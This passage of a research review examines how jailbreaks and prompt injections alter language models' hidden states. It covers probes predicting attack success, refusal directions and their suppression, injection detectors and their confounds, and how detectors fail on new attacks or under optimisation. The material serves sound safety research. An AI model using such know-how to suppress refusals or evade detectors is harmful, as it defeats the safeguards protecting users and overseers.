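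A probe can get high accuracy by exploiting how rare successes are, but this does not raise its AUROC. Always predicting failure would have given an accuracy of 81% on the 300 examples but an AUROC of only 0.5. The AUROC depends on which groups are compared. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), for example, uses it to measure how well harmful prompts can be distinguished from benign ones, and a high value there is not evidence about which attacks succeed.

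The probe's AUROC was 0.971 to 0.976, depending on the layer. The researchers used cross-validation, which tests each example on a probe trained without it. But every request appears six times, once with each system prompt, so a random split puts the same request in both the training and the test data. The probe may have learned to recognise the requests on which the attack usually works. Its AUROC was already 0.971 at layer 4, where the model has done little processing, which fits this explanation. A useful baseline would predict each outcome from the results for the same request under the other five system prompts.

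The researchers also averaged the projections onto the probe's axis for each system prompt and compared the averages with the success rates. The correlation was 0.94, but it was calculated from only six points, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.99. The appendix gives correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 for individual layers. Their p-values match a sample of five points, so these correlations apparently leave out the default condition. Success rates also vary with wording. Under the agreeable personality, the attack succeeded 6% of the time with the original text and 8% to 32% of the time with ten paraphrases.

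Some of the correlation follows from how the researchers built the axis. Suppose successes average 2 on it and failures average −1. A system prompt with a success rate of $q$ then has an average projection of

$$2q-(1-q)=3q-1$$

which is −0.58 at a success rate of 14% and 0.14 at 38%. All the points lie on a straight line, whatever the axis represents. Once a probe separates successes from failures in these 300 examples, a high correlation between the averages is therefore almost guaranteed.

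The test on new system prompts is more informative. Park and colleagues took 15 role prompts that users had shared online, such as those for a philosophy tutor and a performance engineer. The attack's success rate ranged from 4% to 64% across them, compared with 14% by default. The probe trained on the personality prompts had an AUROC of 0.890 here, and the correlation between average projection and success rate was 0.61. The requests were the same 50 as before, so differences in how easy they were could still raise the AUROC. Those differences could not produce the correlation, because every system prompt was tested with the same requests. The correlation is therefore the best evidence in the study that the hidden states track the effect of a system prompt, although average projection accounts for only about 37% of the variation in success rate.

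A probe trained and tested on the role prompts did better, with an AUROC of 0.943 and a correlation of 0.85. The researchers acknowledge that their probes may partly detect features of one family of prompts. They call the axis "refusal-related", but they trained it on success and failure and did not compare it with the usual refusal direction, which is the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests. The study therefore does not show that projection onto that direction would predict success equally well.

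### Attack types left out of training

A probe that works on one attack may fail on another. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict success from the last token's hidden states, averaged over all layers. They used both linear probes and small neural networks, which can also learn curved boundaries. The data contained equal numbers of successes and failures, so guessing would be right half the time.

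When the training and test data included the same attack methods, the probes were more than 80% accurate in both Llama models and Ministral 8B, and at least 70% accurate in Gemma 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Part of this accuracy may come from recognising the attack method. In Ministral, the best method succeeded more than 90% of the time and the median method 26%, so a probe that only identified the method could predict many outcomes correctly. The hidden states do contain this information, since Xu and colleagues found a distinct cluster for each attack method when they plotted successful prompts at an early layer.

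Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful attacks, trained each probe on nine of them and tested it on the tenth. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, many probes did worse than guessing, and only a few exceeded 80%. The probes for Ministral, which the researchers describe as having no explicit safety training, were consistently more accurate on unseen attacks than those for the other models. Nonlinear probes had the same difficulty as linear ones, so the limits of a linear boundary do not fully explain the failures.

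The researchers conclude that different attacks succeed through different features of the prompt. That may be right, but a fixed threshold could also cause some of the probe's errors on unseen attacks. Suppose that, for familiar attacks, failed prompts score below 0 and successful ones score above it. For a new attack, failed prompts score 1 and 2, while successful ones score 3 and 4. The probe ranks both successful prompts above both failed ones, so its AUROC is 1, but with the threshold still at 0 it labels all four as successes and is only 50% accurate. Reporting the AUROC for each unseen attack would have distinguished a shifted threshold from a feature that no longer works. A shifted threshold is a less likely explanation for accuracies below 50%, unless the test sets contained more failed prompts than successful ones.

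Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery could restore refusals under one attack with a vector computed from another. Predicting whether an attack will succeed is harder, because the probe has to detect what separates successful prompts from failed ones within an unfamiliar kind of attack.

### The distance between successes and failures

Xu and colleagues avoid mixing attacks by measuring "depth of disruption", the distance between the average hidden state of one attack's successes and that of its failures. For example, if the two averages are (3, 1) and (1, 3), their cosine similarity is 6/10 = 0.6, so the depth, as a cosine distance, is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

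For most attacks, the two averages differed most in the final layers. The difference appeared abruptly near the output for PAIR and CipherChat (which puts the request into a cipher). It grew gradually from the middle layers onwards for GPTFuzz and MultiJail (which uses other languages). The gradual pattern is more interesting because the first word of the reply comes from the final layer's state, so a difference that appears only there may show little more than which word comes next.

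The depth also uses only averages, so it does not show how well it would classify a single prompt. If two averages are 2 apart, the groups barely overlap when individual states vary by 0.5 around them, but overlap almost completely when they vary by 10. When an attack rarely succeeds, the average for its successes is noisy. Even randomly chosen groups would have averages some distance apart, and shuffling the success and failure labels would show how far. Xu and colleagues computed the depth after they knew the outcomes and did not use it to predict new ones.

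In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers generated ten prompts for each of 12 harmful questions to measure how consistent each attack is. With ReNeLLM, every question had both successes and failures. Comparing the hidden states of successes and failures for the same question would remove differences in topic, which currently contribute to the depth of disruption.

### Prediction and cause

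A measure can predict whether an attack succeeds without influencing the outcome. There is good evidence that the refusal direction does influence whether a model refuses, since Arditi and colleagues stopped refusals by removing it. But that does not establish that differences in how far suffixes shift the hidden states along this direction explain why one suffix works and another fails.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In the first, they reworded harmful requests and found that versions with a lower projection onto the refusal direction were slightly easier to jailbreak. The correlations were −0.08 in Qwen and −0.18 in Llama 3.2, which correspond to less than 1% and about 3% of the variation. In the second, they changed the suffix search on Llama 3.2 to favour a larger push. At the best of six settings, the average success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1%. Favouring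 a larger orthogonal shift raised the number of successes from 29 to 53 in 2,000 pairs. These results suggest that both movements have a weak causal effect on success. The gains at the best settings are somewhat overstated because the researchers chose those settings by their results. Some of the other settings did worse than the ordinary search.

Kirch and colleagues used their probes to edit hidden states at a middle layer while the model processed 100 plain harmful requests and wrote its replies. For a linear probe with weights $\mathbf{w}$, the edit is

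$$h'=h\pm\alpha\mathbf{w}$$

where the sign determines whether the state moves towards predicted success or predicted failure. A nonlinear probe has no single direction, so the researchers adjusted the states in small steps until the probe's output approached a target. They kept only edits that barely changed scores on a general knowledge test.

Edits guided by a nonlinear probe with a single hidden layer were the most effective in both directions. Edits towards success nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers, and edits towards failure reduced it more than a short round of safety training on the same data did. The same kind of probe had often failed to predict success on unfamiliar attacks, so a feature can influence the model's behaviour and still be a poor general predictor. The edits show that the features affect compliance with plain requests, but not that attacks succeed by changing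 those features. Random edits of equal size would have been a useful control.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, a much smaller study, compared four internal measures across 30 pairs of plain and attacked prompts. Only one, how much the attack changed the paths of influence between features, correlated significantly with the attack's success (r = 0.46, p = 0.010). The chance that at least one of four measures would reach this level of significance by luck is about 4%, so the result needs repeating on new prompts. All four attempts to stop attacks by removing selected features failed.

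The work that comes closest to showing that the shift both predicts and causes successful attacks is on vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) computed a direction from the average state of refused harmful requests to that of answered ones, then measured how far adding an image shifted the state along it. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, reducing the noise in harmful images increased both the shift and the attack success rate. They used an image of pure noise to control for the presence of an image. Projections onto the direction separated answered from refused requests with an AUROC above 0.85 in the middle and deep layers, on several sets of requests. Removing the shift lowered the success rate from 77% to 12% on one set with generated images, and adding a shift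 along the direction made the model answer 68% to 80% of the requests it had refused. However, the evidence linking the shift to the success rate comes from only a few types of image, and the method does not apply to text-only attacks because it is based on the effect of adding an image.

### When the prediction holds

The evidence is strongest for one model and one family of attacks. Within each of four models, GCG suffixes with a larger push succeeded more often. Ben-Tov and colleagues found a similar pattern for GCG suffixes with higher dominance.

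The relationship weakens when suffixes come from another model. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues tried suffixes optimised on Llama 3.2 against Qwen. Push still had a positive effect, with a coefficient of 1.34, but the marginal $R^2$ was 0.35, compared with 0.69 for Qwen's own suffixes. No feature had a significant effect when suffixes were transferred from Qwen to Llama 3.2. Almost none of those transfers succeeded, so the regression probably had too few successes to detect an effect.

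Comparisons between different attacks are even less reliable. In Llama-2 7B, Lin and colleagues found that failed PAIR prompts lay closer to the harmless centre than successful GCG prompts, so a threshold that worked for one attack would have misclassified prompts from the other. The results on left-out attacks in the study by Kirch and colleagues suggest the same problem, even though their probes could use the whole hidden state rather than one projection.

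The size of the push is therefore a reasonable way to rank GCG suffixes in a model where someone has already checked the relationship between push and success. It does not give the probability that an attack will succeed, since the same increase brought Qwen's chance to 39% and left Llama 3.2's below 1%. The regression also covers only unreadable suffixes, so it does not test how well push predicts success for personas, rewritten requests or injected instructions.

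## Confounds, controls and the use of shifts for detection

The refusal component can fall without an attack. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) produced a large fall with an ordinary exam instruction to answer with a single letter.

### Refusal and the single-letter instruction

One experiment used WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B received each question in two forms. The multiple-choice form listed four options and told the model to output only the letter of the correct answer. The open-ended form left out the options and asked for an ordinary answer. Llama refused in 3,713 of its 36,680 open-ended replies (10.1%) and Qwen in 375 of 29,344 (1.3%). In the multiple-choice form both models almost never refused, even on questions that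 Llama refused in most of its open-ended attempts.

Epifantsev and colleagues then compared the hidden states with a refusal direction computed from a separate dataset. In Llama, they measured the cosine between the two at layer 11, at the marker that closes the user's turn.

| Prompt | Cosine with refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmful reference requests | 0.34 |
| Open-ended questions that Llama usually refused | 0.11–0.12 |
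| The same questions as multiple choice | 0.035–0.038 |
| Benign reference requests | 0.03 |

They describe this as a threefold fall, which if anything understates the change. Benign requests already score 0.03, so the excess over that baseline fell from about 0.085 to less than 0.01.

The two forms also differ in length, system prompt and the presence of options. To find out which part matters, Epifantsev and colleagues measured the probability that the reply starts with "I", the first word of 99.5% of Llama's refusals and only 1.7% of its other replies. On 154 questions that Llama usually refused when they were open-ended, this probability was about 0.5 without the letter instruction and about 0.05 with it. A sentence that only introduced the question as multiple choice left the probability at 0.34 to 0.52. The wording of the letter instruction and its position in the system prompt or the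 user's message made little difference.

So the instruction lowers refusal, at least as measured by the first word. The cosines were not broken down in the same way, so some of the fall in the table could come from the options or the system prompt. The results for Qwen are too weak to help, because its cosines were near zero in both forms and it refused few questions.

Switching off the ten attention heads that most favoured the answer letters raised the probability of "I" in Llama from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while switching off random heads from the same layers had little effect. This suggests that choosing a letter competes with refusing, although switching off the ten heads restored only a small part of the refusal.

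Many wrappers also dictate the form of the answer, as the closing instructions in Chowdhury and colleagues' role-play prompts do. A fall in refusal under such a wrapper might come partly from the format instruction, and testing this requires a version with the instruction but no persona or story. A single-letter answer also gives much less information than a full one, so a low refusal reading does not by itself show that a jailbreak succeeded.

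### Other confounds and their controls

| What else may differ | Control |
|---|---|
| Length | Random or neutral text of equal length in the same place |
| Format and instructions | A matched benign request in the same wrapper |
| Unusual tokens | Failed suffixes from the same search |
| Topic | A benign request with nearly the same wording |
| Attack method | Failed attacks by the same method |
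| Source of the prompts | Whole datasets and attack families kept out of training |
| Layer and token | A choice made on separate prompts, with results for the alternatives |

A detector can score highly using only length and position. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) trained a classifier on seven numbers, four describing the current position in an agent's conversation and three giving the lengths of the prompt and tool outputs. Without access to the hidden states, the classifier identified the moments just after an injection with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98. Probes on the hidden states scored 0.97 to 1.00 in the same test. Kale and Vishwanath trained these probes using Dong and colleagues' method, so position and length may also have contributed to the high scores that Dong and colleagues reported for agents.

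They then built controls for each attack at the same point of the same task. A "clean twin" has no injection, and a "look-alike" has a harmless notice formatted like the injection. The table gives the median share of prompts flagged across six models, in applications the probes had seen in training.

| Prompt | Should be flagged? | Standard probe | Probe trained with twins and look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
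| Clean twin | No | 80% | 17% |
| Harmless look-alike | No | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | No | 90% | 33% |
| Injected request without its formatting | Yes | 98% | 96% |

The standard probe detects something about the injection, since it ranked attacks above their clean twins with an AUC of 0.87, but most of its false alarms come from the setting. The two controls are not interchangeable. In a separate comparison, adding only the twins to the training data cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, but those on look-alikes only from 96% to 89%. Adding only the look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes to 12%.

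In new applications, the retrained probe flagged only 6% of clean twins but caught just 58% of the unformatted attacks, compared with 95% for the standard probe. Much of this gap comes from where the threshold was set, because the retrained probe still ranked these attacks above their twins more reliably than the standard probe did.

Filler of equal length is also a poor control for an instruction. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) appended texts of similar length to each prompt and measured how well a probe then separated malicious from benign prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, an unrelated fact about the ocean changed the AUC by −0.1 percentage points. An instruction to classify the message as malicious or benign raised it by 3.8 points, and an instruction to label it A or B, without defining the letters, raised it by 3.6. In Gemma 4 12B, even the ocean fact raised it by 1.3.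 These figures measure how well the probe separates the prompts, not how far the hidden states move, but the design would suit studies of attacks well because each text adds one feature while the length stays about the same.

Unusual characters can have a surprisingly large effect close to where the researcher reads the state. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, found that one mistyped letter rotated the state at that token by 43° to 56° on average in three models. The effect fell below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens. The length of the state hardly changed, and for a state of length $R$ a rotation by an angle $\theta$ is a movement of

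$$\lVert h'-h\rVert = 2R\sin(\theta/2)$$

In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing a final question mark with a slash rotated the state at the next token by 26.4°, a movement of 0.46$R$. The states for two unrelated prompts differed by 34.6° on average, or 0.59$R$. Changing one character therefore moved the state about three-quarters as far as changing the whole prompt. An adversarial suffix puts many odd tokens at the end of the prompt, which is a good reason to compare it with failed suffixes and to keep the final characters the same where possible.

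Some confounds come from the choice of texts. In Fay and colleagues' barcode comparison, for example, the clean and poisoned prompts came from different text collections. The system prompt should also stay fixed, because Park and colleagues greatly changed an attack's success rate just by describing a personality in it.

### Do probes for malicious input work on new data?

A probe can use any of these differences, and testing it on prompts from the same datasets will not reveal that it does. *False Sense of Security* trained probes on one benign and one malicious dataset, then tested them on others. The table shows results for four of the seven models, with BeaverTails as the malicious training set.

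| Model | Accuracy on familiar datasets | Accuracy on HarmBench | Accuracy on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.6% | 29.5% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 99.6% | 21.0% | 36.2% |

When probes were trained on another dataset, Forbidden Questions, their accuracy for Llama 3.1 70B fell by 99 percentage points, to 0.4% on AdvBench. Using a larger model evidently does not solve the problem. Probes on the first, middle and last layers failed similarly.

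These falls may be less serious than they look. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, so accuracy on them is the share of requests that the probe flags, and a shifted threshold could account for part of the fall.

The tests of what the probes had learned are more informative. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on familiar datasets, so high accuracy on these datasets does not require hidden states. The researchers also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions as harmful. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions to change their structure, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless, so much of the signal must have come from the form of the request.

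When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether requests were harmful, the models classified at least 96.5% of the AdvBench and HarmBench requests correctly. The probes failed because of what they learned from their training examples, and their failure is poor evidence that the hidden states lack information about harm.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured the loss without a fixed threshold. Fomin collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and trained a probe repeatedly, each time leaving out one dataset for testing.

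| Model | AUC, familiar datasets | AUC, new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The losses are substantial but much smaller than a fall to 0.4%. They may be somewhat overstated, because the AUC for new datasets pools scores from separately trained probes, whose scales can differ.

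One reason for the loss is that many datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe can predict the label by recognising the dataset. A classifier could identify the dataset from Llama's hidden states with 89% accuracy. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy on new datasets by 1.75 points, whereas removing random directions changed almost nothing, so the information about datasets and attacks seems to overlap.

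Some results are more favorable to probes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes clearly outperformed detection from the words alone on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. But much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set, where the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful. In *BASIS* (2026), probes trained on any one of six types of injection ranked the other five perfectly in Qwen 3 8B. This is probably an easier test than transfer to a new dataset, but it shows that probes do not always fail to transfer.

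Detectors also differ in how often they flag harmless prompts that contain sensitive words. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the detector based on neighbours across layers, set several detectors to a false alarm rate of about 5% on ordinary benign prompts. On the prompts with sensitive words, the rate rose to 32% for a classifier of final-layer states but only to 6% for HiddenDetect, which compares states with a refusal vector.

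The best token and layer also vary between datasets. Fomin's probe for Llama detected 65% of HarmBench requests at the final template token and 43% at the last token of the user's message. On LLMail, a set of injections in emails, it detected 29% at the final template token and 71% at the last token of the user's message. Doda found that widening a probe did not reliably make up for a poor reading at the last token. Going from 64 to 1,024 units raised jailbreak detection from 72% to 78% in Llama but lowered it from 64% to 56% in OLMo 3. The prompts that the probe missed had smaller projections onto the direction that separates plain harmful requests from benign ones.

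### A detection study on eight models

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* covers eight models, an unusually wide range. Six are GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, each with and without instruction training. The seventh is a Llama model with its refusal behavior removed. The eighth is Mamba 2.8B, a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running memory instead of using attention.

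On average, the hidden states of benign and jailbreak prompts were broadly similar in length, with small differences at particular layers and token positions. For detection, the researchers stacked the states into a three-way table, or tensor, with one axis for prompts, one for token positions and one for coordinates. They then approximated each entry as

$$X_{ntj}\approx\sum_{r=1}^{20}a_{nr}\,b_{tr}\,c_{jr}$$

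where $n$ is the prompt, $t$ the position and $j$ the coordinate. Each of the 20 terms is a pattern over positions and coordinates, and $a_{nr}$ is its strength in prompt $n$. If a pattern has a strength of 3 in one prompt, a weight of 2 at some position and a weight of 0.5 on some coordinate, it contributes 3 to that entry. The 20 strengths summarise the prompt, and a small classifier uses them to label it as a jailbreak or benign.

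They trained a classifier for each layer and scored it by F1, which combines missed attacks and false alarms:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of jailbreaks caught, $FN$ the number missed and $FP$ the number of benign prompts flagged. F1 was high in all eight models, often from early layers on.

The researchers see this as a sign that jailbreak behaviour has an identifiable internal structure. Results from the models without safety training suggest a simpler explanation, that the classifier mainly detects how jailbreaks are written. GPT-J was not trained to refuse, yet its hidden states also separate the two kinds of prompt, and most of the jailbreak examples use personas, role-play or instructions to ignore rules. Prompt length could also contribute, because every prompt in the tensor needs the same number of positions, so the shorter ones are padded.

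In a second experiment, the researchers used the classifiers to block attacks on the Llama model without refusal. Whenever a layer's classifier put the probability of a jailbreak above 0.7, the model skipped that layer. This blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left the replies to 94 of 100 benign prompts intact, which gives an F1 of 0.85. Skipping only the attention outputs blocked 61 jailbreaks and left 92 benign replies intact.

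However, the evaluation counted truncated, repetitive or incoherent replies to jailbreaks as blocked, and skipping layers can easily damage a model's output. The results on benign prompts do not rule out damage as an explanation, because a low classifier score would have prevented skipping on those prompts. Skipping the same number of randomly chosen layers on the same jailbreaks would show how much of the blocking comes from damage.

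The study uses separate prompts for the blocking test, and the unaligned models are a useful comparison even though they weaken the study's interpretation. It does not report matching prompts for length, testing benign requests in jailbreak wrappers, or comparing failed with successful attacks. The test jailbreaks come from the same collection as the training jailbreaks, and none of them are optimised suffixes. The study is therefore good evidence that this style of prompt is recognisable in many models, but weak evidence about how the prompts defeat refusal.

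### Detecting attacks in use

A detector that relies on one fixed direction or region may have particular trouble with new attack families. The seven families that Dang and colleagues plotted did not all fall in one region, although plots alone cannot rule out a shared direction.

Because attacks are rare, a probe with a high AUC can still raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose 1% of a million tool outputs contain an attack, and a probe catches 95% of the attacks and flags 1% of the other outputs. The probe raises 9,500 correct alarms and 9,900 false ones. That many false alarms may be acceptable if a slower check follows, as in the systems that Kale and Vishwanath have in mind, but not if the probe blocks text by itself.

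Detection rates should also leave out attacks that would have failed anyway. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) proposes calculating the rate only over replies that a judge has marked as harmful, and choosing the probe's layer by performance on unseen attack templates. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), every method tested missed at least 1% of jailbreak queries. Attackers who optimise against a known detector can make the hidden states of attacked and harmless prompts hard to separate.

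### A protocol for measuring a shift

1. Fix the model, system prompt, chat template and decoding method. Choose the layer and token on prompts that play no part in the final test.
2. Record the plain request, the attacked request and a control of equal length. For a wrapper, add a matched benign request inside the same wrapper, and for an injection, an innocuous instruction in the same place and format.
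3. Report the signed projection and the orthogonal shift as well as any cosine or distance, along with typical values for plain harmful and harmless requests.
4. Judge what the replies contain, sample several where decoding is random, and compare successful with failed attacks by the same method.
5. Test any predictor on new requests, datasets and attack families. Compare it with a baseline that uses only length, position or words.
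6. To claim a cause, reverse the measured shift and check that refusal returns for harmful requests but not for their benign counterparts. Include a random edit of equal size.

Most of the experiments on how attacks work used open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, mainly from the Llama (including Vicuna), Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. The evidence for larger models is narrower. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction in models of up to 72 billion parameters, and *False Sense of Security* tested probes on models up to the same size. Dong and colleagues probed models of up to 2.8 trillion parameters for exposure to injections. The evidence for closed models consists of the Gemini probes and a few prompts traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The only state-space model studied is Mamba 2.8B.
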